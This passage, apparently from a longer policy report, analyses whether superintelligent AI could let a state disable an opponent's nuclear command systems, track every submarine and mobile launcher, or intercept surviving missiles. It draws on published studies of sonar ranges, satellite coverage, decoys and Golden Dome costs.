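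An attacker also needs lasting, hidden access. Staying inside a network risks discovery, and Lindsay notes that the attacker has to keep receiving information from the intrusion to know whether it still works. A superintelligence might hide much better than human hackers, and it might not need to stay as long if it could find new flaws in hours. But an attacker that breaks in only at the last moment has little time to discover that the defender recently replaced part of the system.

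Defenders will have AI too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable held that February, describes searching for software flaws as one of the lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear systems. Defenders have some advantages in this search because they can read their own designs and test the real equipment. But fixing flaws has often been harder than finding them. One team in the GAO's 2018 report found that a programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment.

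Defenders can also prove that a program is free of certain flaws. In formal verification, somebody writes a precise statement of what the program must do and a mathematical proof that the code does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, but AI can now write such proofs much faster.

If the proof and its assumptions are correct, even a superintelligence cannot find a flaw of the kind the proof rules out. But the assumptions usually include hardware that works as designed, and a proof about software does not protect against someone deceiving an officer. Verifying every part of American NC3 would also be difficult. It would be more realistic to verify the independent backup that Lin recommends, which would perform only the minimum functions needed for nuclear command. A small system that does little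 more than authenticate and deliver a short order is among the best candidates for formal verification.

A superintelligence would probably make it much easier to delay retaliation by minutes or hours, especially if the defender's AI were far behind. Permanently silencing Russian or American command systems seems unlikely, because every link would have to fail and stay failed while people worked to restore it. Silencing Britain's might even cause retaliation, since a submarine captain who hears nothing from home may eventually open the prime minister's letter of last resort. Russia's Perimeter system, if it still works, might also pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker once nuclear explosions had begun. North Korea, with a small arsenal and weaker cyber defences, would be much more exposed.

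### An advantage that nobody can show

States can display their nuclear weapons because an opponent who knows about the weapons still can't stop them. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their bases. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this openness helped keep the peace, since both sides could see roughly how much they would lose in a war.

By contrast, revealing a cyber capability against NC3 can weaken it. If Washington told Moscow that it could block Russian launch orders, Moscow would want proof. Enough detail to convince the Russians would also help them repair the flaw, while a vague claim would sound like a bluff. Within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, defenders had patched the flaws it used. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that such capabilities are much better for winning a war than for deterring one.

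This could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose the United States has secretly disabled North Korea's command system and the two countries then confront each other. American leaders see no need to back down because they no longer fear retaliation. North Korean leaders also stand firm because they don't know their deterrent has stopped working. Lindsay later listed 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation and judged this one the most dangerous because it could give even clear-thinking leaders reasons to go to war. He considers all 21 very unlikely.

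A government that found an intruder in its command system might panic and use its weapons while it could, but it might instead conclude that it was weaker than it had thought and offer a compromise.

A superintelligence could partly solve the attacker's problem. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that secrecy matters less when an attacker has several ways in, or when the victim cannot make repairs in time. An attacker that knew of dozens of separate flaws could reveal one as proof and keep the rest secret. But the victim would then know not to trust its computers, and might send orders by courier or delegate authority to its commanders. It could also take back any concessions once it had repaired its systems, so the attacker would be under pressure to use its advantage quickly.

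### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

States have good reasons to spy on each other's nuclear command systems in a crisis, including to reassure themselves that no attack is coming. Lin describes a scenario in which the United States finds Russian or Chinese hackers inside its nuclear command system. The hackers only want to know whether the United States is preparing to use nuclear weapons, but American officials fear they are trying to disable the US deterrent.

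According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a network's operator often cannot distinguish an intrusion meant for spying from one that prepares an attack. Acton adds that analysing malicious software takes time, which leaders may not have. Even if the analysis showed that a program could only spy, the intruder might use the same flaw to install a destructive one. American policy explicitly allows for a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems, so mistaking spying for an attack could be disastrous.

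An intruder may also have no interest in nuclear weapons. Some American satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and an enemy might attack them to win a conventional battle. Malicious software could spread by accident from an ordinary military network to a nuclear one. A third country might break in, and the victim might blame the opponent it was already confronting.

A country that believes its opponent is skilled at cyberattacks could suspect one when none has occurred. A false warning of a missile attack is disproved within half an hour, when no warheads arrive, but a false suspicion of a cyberattack may persist because the victim would expect a skilled attacker to leave no trace. If the 2010 outage in Wyoming had happened during a confrontation with a country known to have a superintelligence, officers would have found it very difficult to believe that a loose circuit card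 had caused it.

There is little evidence about how often such fears would lead to war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* says that researchers might largely agree that hacking creates dangerous incentives to use nuclear weapons, but that they cannot yet tell which paths to nuclear use are likely.

Fear of hacking could increase the danger in peacetime too. Acton suggests that a state might remove the electronic locks on its weapons, in case a hacker used them to prevent an authorized launch. It might also give launch authority to lower-ranking officers who can pass on an order without electronic communications. Either step would make an unauthorized launch easier.

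## Could AI find every submarine and mobile missile?

To exploit a delay in retaliation, an attacker has to find the weapons that survived its first strike. Most would be on submarines at sea and mobile launchers away from their garrisons.

To destroy a submarine or mobile missile, an attacker must detect it, track it, and get a weapon there before the target moves away. A navy detects a submarine when, for example, a seabed microphone picks up its propeller noise. It tracks the submarine if it still knows the submarine's location an hour or a week later. Many predictions that the oceans will become "transparent" are about detection, but a disarming strike requires the attacker to track every target until the weapons arrive.

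The area where a target could be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. After an hour, a submarine moving at 5 knots, about the speed of a jogger, could be anywhere in an area of 79 square nautical miles. After a day, the area is about 45,000 square nautical miles, which is larger than Greece.

Launchers are faster. If we ignore the limits that roads impose, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes and 5,000 after an hour. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres, four would cover the smaller area, but the larger one would take at least 64. A land-based missile takes half an hour to fly between continents, so even with a perfect sighting at launch, the attacker would need at least 16 warheads for each moving launcher, unless it could redirect them in flight.

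These numbers are much lower if launchers keep to roads. After an hour on one road without junctions, a launcher is somewhere on an 80-kilometre stretch, which eight warheads would cover.

### Looking through seawater

Radar can find an aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, but it fails under water because salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters the sea sets off electric currents, which use up its energy. At typical radar frequencies, the wave loses most of its energy within about a centimetre. Sound travels much farther, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening.

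Most of the figures below come from *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), which assesses how well American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines can survive. Tom Stefanick has researched undersea warfare since 1985. His sonar ranges come from Chinese studies of the Yellow Sea and the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed by a ship | Noise from the submarine | 1–6 km if the submarine is slow, up to 49 km if it is fast | Quiet submarines, noisy seas |
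| Passive sonar on the seabed | The same | 5–63 km if slow, 50–90 km if fast | Cannot follow the submarine |
| Active sonar | Echoes of its own sound pulses | 3.5–5 km, sometimes more | Reveals the searcher |
| Magnetic detector | The steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km | Signal fades very quickly |
| Electric-field sensor | Currents between different metals in the hull | Tens of metres | Range |
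| Radar satellite | Traces of the wake on the surface | Fast, shallow submarines | Slow, deep submarines leave almost no trace |
| Laser satellite | Light reflected from the hull | At best about 200 metres deep, according to Pimpale | Cloud |

Passive sonar ranges vary so much partly because the sea's background noise varies. In the deep South China Sea, it can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping has recently increased the noise about tenfold every decade. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, a tenfold increase in noise cuts a passive sonar's range by about two-thirds. Submarines have also become quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew having heard the other vessel.

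Active sonar works even if a submarine makes no noise, so it has become more important as submarines have become quieter. But its pulse has to travel to the submarine and back, while the submarine's crew can detect the pulse after a one-way trip, so they can usually detect the sonar from much farther away than it can detect the submarine. They can then avoid it.

Some developers of quantum magnetic sensors say they could detect a submarine from six kilometres away. Because the magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, detecting a submarine at six kilometres instead of one requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Stefanick adds that such a sensor would be very easy to fool with decoys that imitate a submarine's magnetic signal.

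Satellites can cover far more ocean than any ship. A moving submarine disturbs the water behind it, and radar can sometimes detect the effects at the surface. Pimpale wants a large constellation of radar satellites to look for these wakes. But missile submarines on patrol are normally slow and deep, and in a Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites, low speed, depth and strong wind each sharply reduced the chance of detection.

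Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which could find even a stationary submarine. Stefanick's rough calculation suggests this would take a 2-kilowatt laser, about a fifth as powerful as the smallest laser weapons. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 kilometres a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 one-joule pulses a second to hit a ten-metre-wide hull three times as it passes. Engineers could probably build such a laser, but it would not work through cloud, which covers 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait on average. It would also detect other objects of about the same width, such as a large whale.

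### From a sighting to a track

Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily. To keep track of them, he would use underwater drones, which he expects AI to make much more capable.

Drones have trouble following a submarine for long. One Chinese study estimated that a large drone with an advanced power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at about 9 kilometres an hour, which would take 12 days. A nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months, so drones would have to work in relays, with the next drone close enough to receive its signal to take over. Stefanick assumes they could signal over 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Even if a state could mass-produce them, the submarine's crew might hear their signals.

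Without a relay, the attacker would have to search. Stefanick works through a campaign against five Russian or five Chinese submarines in about 3 million square kilometres of sea. Ten American attack submarines search, two in each missile submarine's patrol area, moving at 10 kilometres an hour and detecting everything within 10 kilometres. The scenario favours the attacker because there are no false alarms, the Americans know the boundaries of each patrol area, and nobody tries to stop them.

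Each pair searches 400 square kilometres an hour, so it would need 63 days to cover its 600,000 square kilometres once. That would be enough if the target stayed still. A moving target can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, which makes the search random. The chance of having found it after *t* days is then

1 − e^(−*t*/63)

The chance of having found a particular one of the five reaches about 95 per cent after roughly 180 days. The chance of having found all five is then 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is only about 10 per cent.

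If AI doubled the detection range, it would halve these times. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all five within a day, the hunters would have to search nearly 300 times as fast as in Stefanick's example. American missile submarines would be even harder to find, because they can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific.

False alarms make the search harder. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, and a network of sensors checks each square kilometre once an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the network reports 100 false contacts an hour and at most ten real ones. Its operators can reduce false alarms by making it less sensitive, but then it will miss submarines with faint signals. Software that joins contacts into tracks may also join false ones and report submarines that don't exist. Stefanick writes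 that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking algorithm can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

An attacker can avoid much of this by following each submarine from the moment it leaves port. This may be the most promising method against Britain's one patrolling submarine, because all four British missile submarines share a base. But the defender also knows where its submarines come out, so it can concentrate its own sensors there. A missile submarine can lead a pursuer past a line of these sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

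Russia and China keep their submarines mostly in seas near their own coasts, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can protect them. Graham and Singer describe a Chinese network of sensors from the seabed to space, part of a strategy known as Transparent Ocean, meant to detect foreign submarines anywhere in the western Pacific. The network could threaten American submarines hunting Chinese ones, but it would be much less of a threat to American missile submarines, which can reach their targets from distant parts of the ocean.

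### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The best evidence that a navy can track missile submarines comes from the Cold War. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015), the United States tracked them far better than most outside experts believed.

The US Navy had a network of seabed microphones called SOSUS, which picked up sound travelling through a channel in the deep ocean. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. The channel lies where sound is slowest and keeps bending it back towards the centre, so it can travel hundreds of miles. SOSUS could not pinpoint a submarine, but it narrowed the search for aircraft and attack submarines. American attack submarines then followed some Soviet missile submarines for entire patrols, so closely that in 1970 alone at least three collided with the submarines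 they were trailing.

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union introduced submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from Soviet home waters. Those waters were too shallow for the deep sound channel. The US Navy responded with towed microphones and temporary seabed networks, and it reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

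An admiral's recollection is weaker evidence than a record of how many submarines the navy was following on a given day, and much of the other evidence remains classified. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but expected critics to object to how often they relied on words such as "likely" and "could have". Long and Green do not argue that the United States could have destroyed the whole Soviet force, but their account gives good reason for caution about public estimates of what navies can do. In the 1950s, many RAND analysts thought nobody could find Soviet air bases, while the Air Force was already locating them, partly by debriefing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union.

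Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage in quietness. The country also has fewer attack submarines (50 in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985) and would need them for other work in a war over Taiwan. He concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, because the technology that helps attackers find them will help defenders more.

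Sanchez (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The only real improvement he found was the use of AI to process passive sonar, which he considered incremental.

Others expect submarines to lose their ability to hide. *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warned that by the 2050s the task of avoiding detection might become "insuperable". An article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that AI and connected sensors could make the oceans transparent as early as the 2030s. Stefanick and Sanchez seem more convincing about the next decade or two, because they ask what each sensor can physically detect. Their confidence is harder to extend to a world with superintelligence, in which 20 years of research might take much less time.

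### Hunting launchers on land

Mobile launchers are easier to detect than submarines. Radar works on land, day or night and through cloud, and launchers for intercontinental missiles are large. The Soviet SS-25 launcher weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads. It also travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, all of which might use their radios. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that many countries transport warheads separately, with their own crews, which creates more messages to intercept. Hacked security cameras and mobile phones could also reveal where the vehicles are.

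The United States began a major effort to find Soviet launchers in 1985, under a presidential directive that called for an urgent programme. The goal, according to an official history of the National Security Agency, was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. The effort relied heavily on intercepted signals. Satellites could locate a radio to within several kilometres, and a decoded message might identify the exact site. The Pentagon also worked on a stealthy drone to watch launchers continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready. It is unclear how well any of this worked, because the history's two pages on the agency's contribution are entirely blacked out.

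In the best-known hunt for mobile missile launchers, during the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scuds and could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher. Long and Green think this is a misleading guide to nuclear war. The Americans had not studied the Scuds' hiding places before the war, and the Iraqis avoided radio by using couriers and telephone lines, which would be awkward for a nuclear force that had to receive orders quickly. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, a Russian mobile nuclear missile. Perhaps most importantly, the pilots had conventional bombs, so they needed to know exactly where a launcher was.

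These are good objections, but they don't show that a hunt for nuclear forces would succeed. A state that saw the danger could send orders by courier, as the Iraqis did. The orders would arrive more slowly, but there would be no transmissions to intercept.

Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. It combined intelligence, covert operations and conventional forces, and according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, it significantly reduced Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles. Iran still fired hundreds of them at Israel. A defender can count that as a success when the missiles are conventional, but it would be a catastrophe if they were nuclear.

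The 2026 war with Iran is less informative about mobile launchers, though it does show a danger of relying on fast targeting. American forces used AI to help choose targets very quickly, but one strike hit a school, and press reports partly blamed outdated intelligence. Information about a launcher can go out of date within minutes, much sooner than information about a building, so choosing targets faster helps only if the information is updated just as quickly.

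Whether launchers can hide from satellites depends on their crews' skill. Lieber and Press looked only at North Korea, but Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), doubted that a proposed American radar-satellite system could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently. He still thought the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads.

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other scholars had vastly underestimated how difficult tracking is because they implicitly assumed that the missiles' crews would operate them badly. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so if one passes every half hour, a crew can drive for 20 minutes and hide under a bridge before the next arrives. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that MacDonald also describes other countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting and building decoy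 vehicles. In a crisis, a state might also attack the satellites, which would leave gaps in coverage but might start the war it was trying to prevent.

More satellites would make these short drives riskier. If a constellation were large enough to watch every road continuously, crews could no longer wait for a gap in coverage. They would have to stay under cover or make the attacker follow many vehicles that looked the same.

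### What AI adds

Intelligence agencies already collect more images and signals than people can examine. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that searching this material for launchers is in many ways a proven use of AI, and that it could shrink the areas an attacker would have to search and bombard by orders of magnitude. China displays many of its launchers in parades, which gives programmers pictures for training AI to recognize them.

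AI can also combine evidence from different sensors, which specialists call sensor fusion. Suppose a sonar and a magnetic detector each detect a nearby submarine 80 per cent of the time and each give a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent and the system reports a submarine only when both detect one, false alarms fall to one in a million checks, but the chance of detecting the submarine falls to 64 per cent. A better system would take into account the strength of each signal, so that a loud noise could make up for a faint magnetic trace.

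Combining the sensors' raw data works better than combining their separate results, because signals that are too weak to indicate a target individually may do so together. But this requires moving far more data, which is difficult under water. Different sensors may also raise the same false alarm. A cargo ship is loud and made of steel, so it could set off both an acoustic sensor and a magnetic one.

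On land, combining data from different sources would help an attacker tell missile launchers from other lorries. A satellite image might show a large vehicle entering a forest, an intercepted call might mention a fuel delivery there, and years of records might show that crews often use that road. An AI system could check this kind of evidence for every vehicle in a country, all day. It could also use records of where launchers went on earlier exercises to send a drone to the most likely places first.

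At sea, the gains so far seem smaller. Stefanick reports that neural networks, the type of software behind most modern AI, still perform worse when a submarine's sound is faint against the background noise. They tend to work best when combined with models of ocean physics. He also thinks defenders will have better training data, since they can record their home waters continuously and know which submarines there are their own.

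### Would deception and mathematics defeat a superintelligence?

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, gives two reasons in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) to doubt that AI will make nuclear forces easy to find. AI improves deception as well as detection, and some of the problems an attacker must solve may be computationally intractable, meaning even an enormous computer could not solve them exactly in a reasonable time.

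Matching sightings is one such problem. If a satellite photographs 20 identical launchers twice, an hour apart, there are more than two billion billion ways to pair the launchers in the two pictures. Computers can still find the best match between two pictures quickly, but nobody knows a method for matching three or more at once that is fast for every large case.

This would probably not stop a superintelligence. An attacker needs only a good approximation, and real cases are often much easier than the worst ones. The problem also gets easier if the satellite takes pictures more often. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves less than 700 metres in a minute, so with a picture every minute, there would rarely be much doubt about which vehicle was which.

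Missing information is a more serious obstacle. If hardly any of a submarine's sound reaches a sensor, better analysis can recover only limited information. Averaging measurements helps, but detecting a signal ten times fainter takes about 100 times as many measurements, and the submarine keeps moving in the meantime. A superintelligence using the same sensors would face the same limit, but it could design better ones and might discover an effect of submarines on the ocean that nobody has thought to measure. Stefanick himself wants the United States to keep researching ocean physics in case it has missed a useful combination of effects.

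Geist's argument about deception is stronger, though it applies better to some tricks than others. In 2019 he and Marjory Blumenthal suggested that military deception would be AI's "killer app". Russia is developing an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has a stated range of about 1,400 kilometres. It might pass for a submarine on a distant microphone, but it lacks the echo and magnetic field of a 170-metre steel hull, so a superintelligence with several kinds of sensor nearby could probably tell the difference. It would have to get those sensors close to every decoy before the real submarine moved on.

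Fake launchers have a similar weakness. A cheap decoy may look right in a photograph but be too light to leave the right tracks or too cool in infrared. Even so, the attacker has to be almost perfect at telling real launchers from decoys. If it recognizes each real launcher 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it still has about a one in three chance of dismissing at least one of 40 real launchers as a decoy. It could attack the suspected decoys as well, but that would take many more warheads.

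Even a superintelligence could not predict where a missile would go if the crew chose the missile's shelter by rolling dice. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack all the shelters to be sure of destroying the missiles. President Reagan cancelled the plan. A superintelligence might still use small clues to find a missile after it moved, such as how much electricity a shelter used or what a guard told his family.

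Indirect clues may be the greatest danger to hidden forces. During the Cold War, the US Navy tapped Soviet cables and learned things about Soviet patrols that no sonar could have revealed. A superintelligence might similarly work out where a submarine was going from repair schedules, food orders and stolen messages. A captain who chose the route at sea and told nobody would be much harder to predict, though. The defender might not know which clues its opponent could read, and could go on trusting a hiding place that no longer worked.

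With a large lead and enough satellites, a superintelligence could probably track most of a small country's launchers, such as North Korea's. Finding all of Russia's or China's would be much harder if their crews had time to disperse and used tunnels, decoys and radio silence. Submarines would be even harder to find, because the attacker would need a lot of new equipment in or above the sea, and the defender would probably notice at least some of it. The American fleet would be the hardest to find. A breakthrough in sensing could change this, but an attacker would still need to follow every submarine at once, including any that had left port before the new sensors were in place.

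## Could missile defence stop the weapons that survive?

If some of the victim's missiles survive a first strike and take off, the attacker can escape retaliation only by shooting them down. A long-range missile flies in three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts less than a minute.

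The physicist Laura Grego helped lead a detailed public study of all three, the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). It examined whether the United States could stop one or ten missiles from North Korea. Russian and Chinese missiles are more numerous and more sophisticated, so they would be harder to stop than any attack in the study.

### The boost phase: too little time

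A missile is a good target while its engines burn, because it is bright and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, but it is hard to reach in time. North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. Sensors need about 45 seconds to confirm the launch and work out the missile's path, which leaves an interceptor about two minutes. Interceptors on land, ships or aircraft would usually have to start within about 500 kilometres of the missile, which is impossible if it is launched from deep inside Russia or China.

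Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country. The US Air Force began a programme to develop them in 1961, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the current American plan as more or less the Reagan-era Brilliant Pebbles system. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so it cannot stay above a launch site. An interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second covers at most 480 kilometres in two minutes. A circle of that radius is about one five-hundredth of the area the satellites fly over, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far from a given launch site to reach it in that time.

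About 500 interceptors would therefore be enough only if their circles fitted together perfectly. Because the satellites keep moving, preventing gaps takes about three times as many. The table gives the American Physical Society's estimates.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel, burns for 289 seconds) | 400 | 500 |
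| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel, burns for 170 seconds) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The figure of 1,600 interceptors for one Hwasong-18 depends on assumptions that favour the defence: the interceptors never fail, the missile takes no evasive action, and the system fires almost automatically and does not try to protect Alaska or the northernmost American cities. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats 1,600 as roughly the number needed to destroy one such missile "reliably", but the American Physical Society calculated only that this number would keep at least one interceptor within range at all times.

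Stopping ten missiles launched together takes ten times as many orbiting interceptors as stopping one. If the launches are at least 200 seconds apart, however, a constellation sized for one missile can handle them one by one, because new interceptors move into range between launches.

Other estimates differ mainly because they assume different attacks. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute considered a single missile and calculated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth (quoted in Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) considered ten missiles launched almost at once and arrived at 7,800 satellites. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, air resistance would bring each one down after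 about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

### The midcourse phase: decoys

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the only system now protecting the American mainland from long-range missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" that steers into a warhead during the midcourse phase and destroys it by the force of the collision.

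The midcourse phase is long enough that the defence may get more than one attempt. But there is no air to slow light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms. The state firing the missile can make balloons that look like the warhead, or hide the warhead inside a balloon. It can also give every object a different shape and temperature so that the warhead doesn't stand out. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor first detects these objects as points of light about a minute before impact, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

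The system has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. These tests were easier than stopping a real attack would be. In every successful one, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When the testers included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. Even so, the Pentagon's testing office judges that the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

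American commanders would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success, as in the tests, and failures are independent, at least one of four will succeed 96 per cent of the time. But at four per object, the system's 44 interceptors cover only 11 objects. A single missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing balloons could use them all up. Extra interceptors also help very little if they all share a design flaw or all home in on the wrong object.

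A retaliating state could also blind the defence's main tracking radars by exploding a warhead in space. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the radars could not follow warheads behind it.

### The terminal phase: small defended areas

The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes. An interceptor therefore has to start from very near the target, and each site can protect only a small area, such as one city or military base. The attacker can aim at undefended places instead.

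The best recent evidence on missile defence in war comes from Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, and about half failed on their own. The American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. That was a good result against conventional warheads aimed mostly at air bases. But Iran had given advance warning, and its missiles travelled less than half as fast as intercontinental ones.

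### What three layers can do

A state could combine all three kinds of defence. Suppose a retaliating state launches 100 warheads and each layer stops 80 per cent of those that reach it. On average, 20 get past the first layer, four past the second and 0.8 past the third. If the outcomes are independent, each warhead has a 99.2 per cent chance of being stopped, so the chance of stopping all 100 is

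0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

If every warhead is aimed at a city, a defence that lets through less than one warhead per attack on average can still leave at least one city hit in more than half of attacks.

The result depends heavily on how well each layer works. If each stopped 92 per cent instead of 80, the chance of stopping all 100 warheads would rise from 45 to 95 per cent. If decoys completely defeated the midcourse layer and the other two still stopped 80 per cent each, four warheads would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 100 would be less than 2 per cent.

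### What it costs to stop one more missile

The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten to one against the defence.

The cost ratio is far worse for orbiting interceptors. The CBO's constellation has 780 satellites for each of the ten missiles, at an average of $22 million per satellite. Stopping an eleventh missile launched with the rest would take another $17 billion worth of satellites. The American Physical Society puts the price of a missile at about $20 million, which makes the ratio roughly 860 to one, before the cost of replacing satellites. The Society's own estimate, based on older prices, was about 1,000 to one. Even if a missile cost $200 million, the ratio would be 86 to one. The defence would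 do better against missiles scattered across a country as large as Russia, because different satellites would be in range of different launch sites.

In 1985 Paul Nitze, who was then advising President Reagan on arms control, proposed that missile defences be deployed only if they were effective, could survive a direct attack, and were "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding defences had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome them. Otherwise the opponent could build more missiles. Orbiting interceptors clearly fail the cost test at present prices, and they may not survive an attack either. An opponent with anti-satellite weapons could start shooting them down before the constellation was complete.

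Grego and her colleagues also argue that defence gives decisive protection against nuclear missiles only once it is nearly perfect, but opponents start reacting much earlier. Because major weapons take a decade or more to develop, planners prepare for the defences they might face in 20 years and tend to assume the worst. The study's examples are Russia's Sarmat, a heavy missile that can carry many warheads and decoys, and China's hundreds of new silos.

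This is a strong argument against trying to defend a whole country from Russia or China. It is a weaker argument against a partial defence, which might still help against an accidental launch or a small arsenal. The American Physical Society acknowledged that people see these uses for a partial defence but did not assess them.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for defences against missile attacks by any country, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has more modest priorities. On 17 September 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, said it would concentrate on attacks by "rogue" states and on surprise attacks against American leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems. A second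 stage, due by 2035, depends on new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The CBO estimates that a system meeting the executive order's requirements would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with orbiting interceptors making up about 60 per cent of that. The Pentagon had refused to brief the CBO on its plans, so the two figures probably cover different systems as well as different periods. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the CBO had to assume the number and types of interceptors. Even the system the CBO costed could not fully stop a large Russian or Chinese attack.

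Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors. The tests involved moving data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion. Flight tests begin in 2027. To pass the next stage, a company has to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile.

Funding for Golden Dome is uncertain. The Pentagon had committed 90 per cent of the programme's money by August 2026, according to *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (Aerospace America, 2026). In November, Republican-led appropriators sharply cut a $17 billion request for the programme in a draft bill, according to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that week that work was continuing on money committed earlier (Minadeo, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden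 Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

### What AI could improve

AI might help most with telling warheads from decoys. It could combine radar, satellite and kill vehicle observations of how each object wobbles, cools and reflects light to estimate which objects are most likely to be warheads. If the defence fired four interceptors at each possible warhead, narrowing 11 possibilities to three would reduce the number of interceptors needed from 44 to 12.

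To learn the difference, though, an AI system needs examples, and the defender is unlikely to have detailed information about an opponent's decoys. The American Physical Society thinks a state could adequately test a warhead-hiding balloon on the ground, where nobody else can watch. A program trained on American decoys might misidentify Chinese ones with high confidence, and China could change its designs if it suspected the program had learned them.

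If a balloon with a warhead inside looks exactly like an empty one to every available sensor, a superintelligence could not tell them apart by analysing the sensor data, even if it had simulated thousands of possible decoys from the laws of physics or stolen the real designs. The defence would have to measure something else, such as how each object moves when pushed by a laser or a puff of gas. An empty balloon would change course far more than one containing a warhead. That would require new equipment in space, some of it close to the objects.

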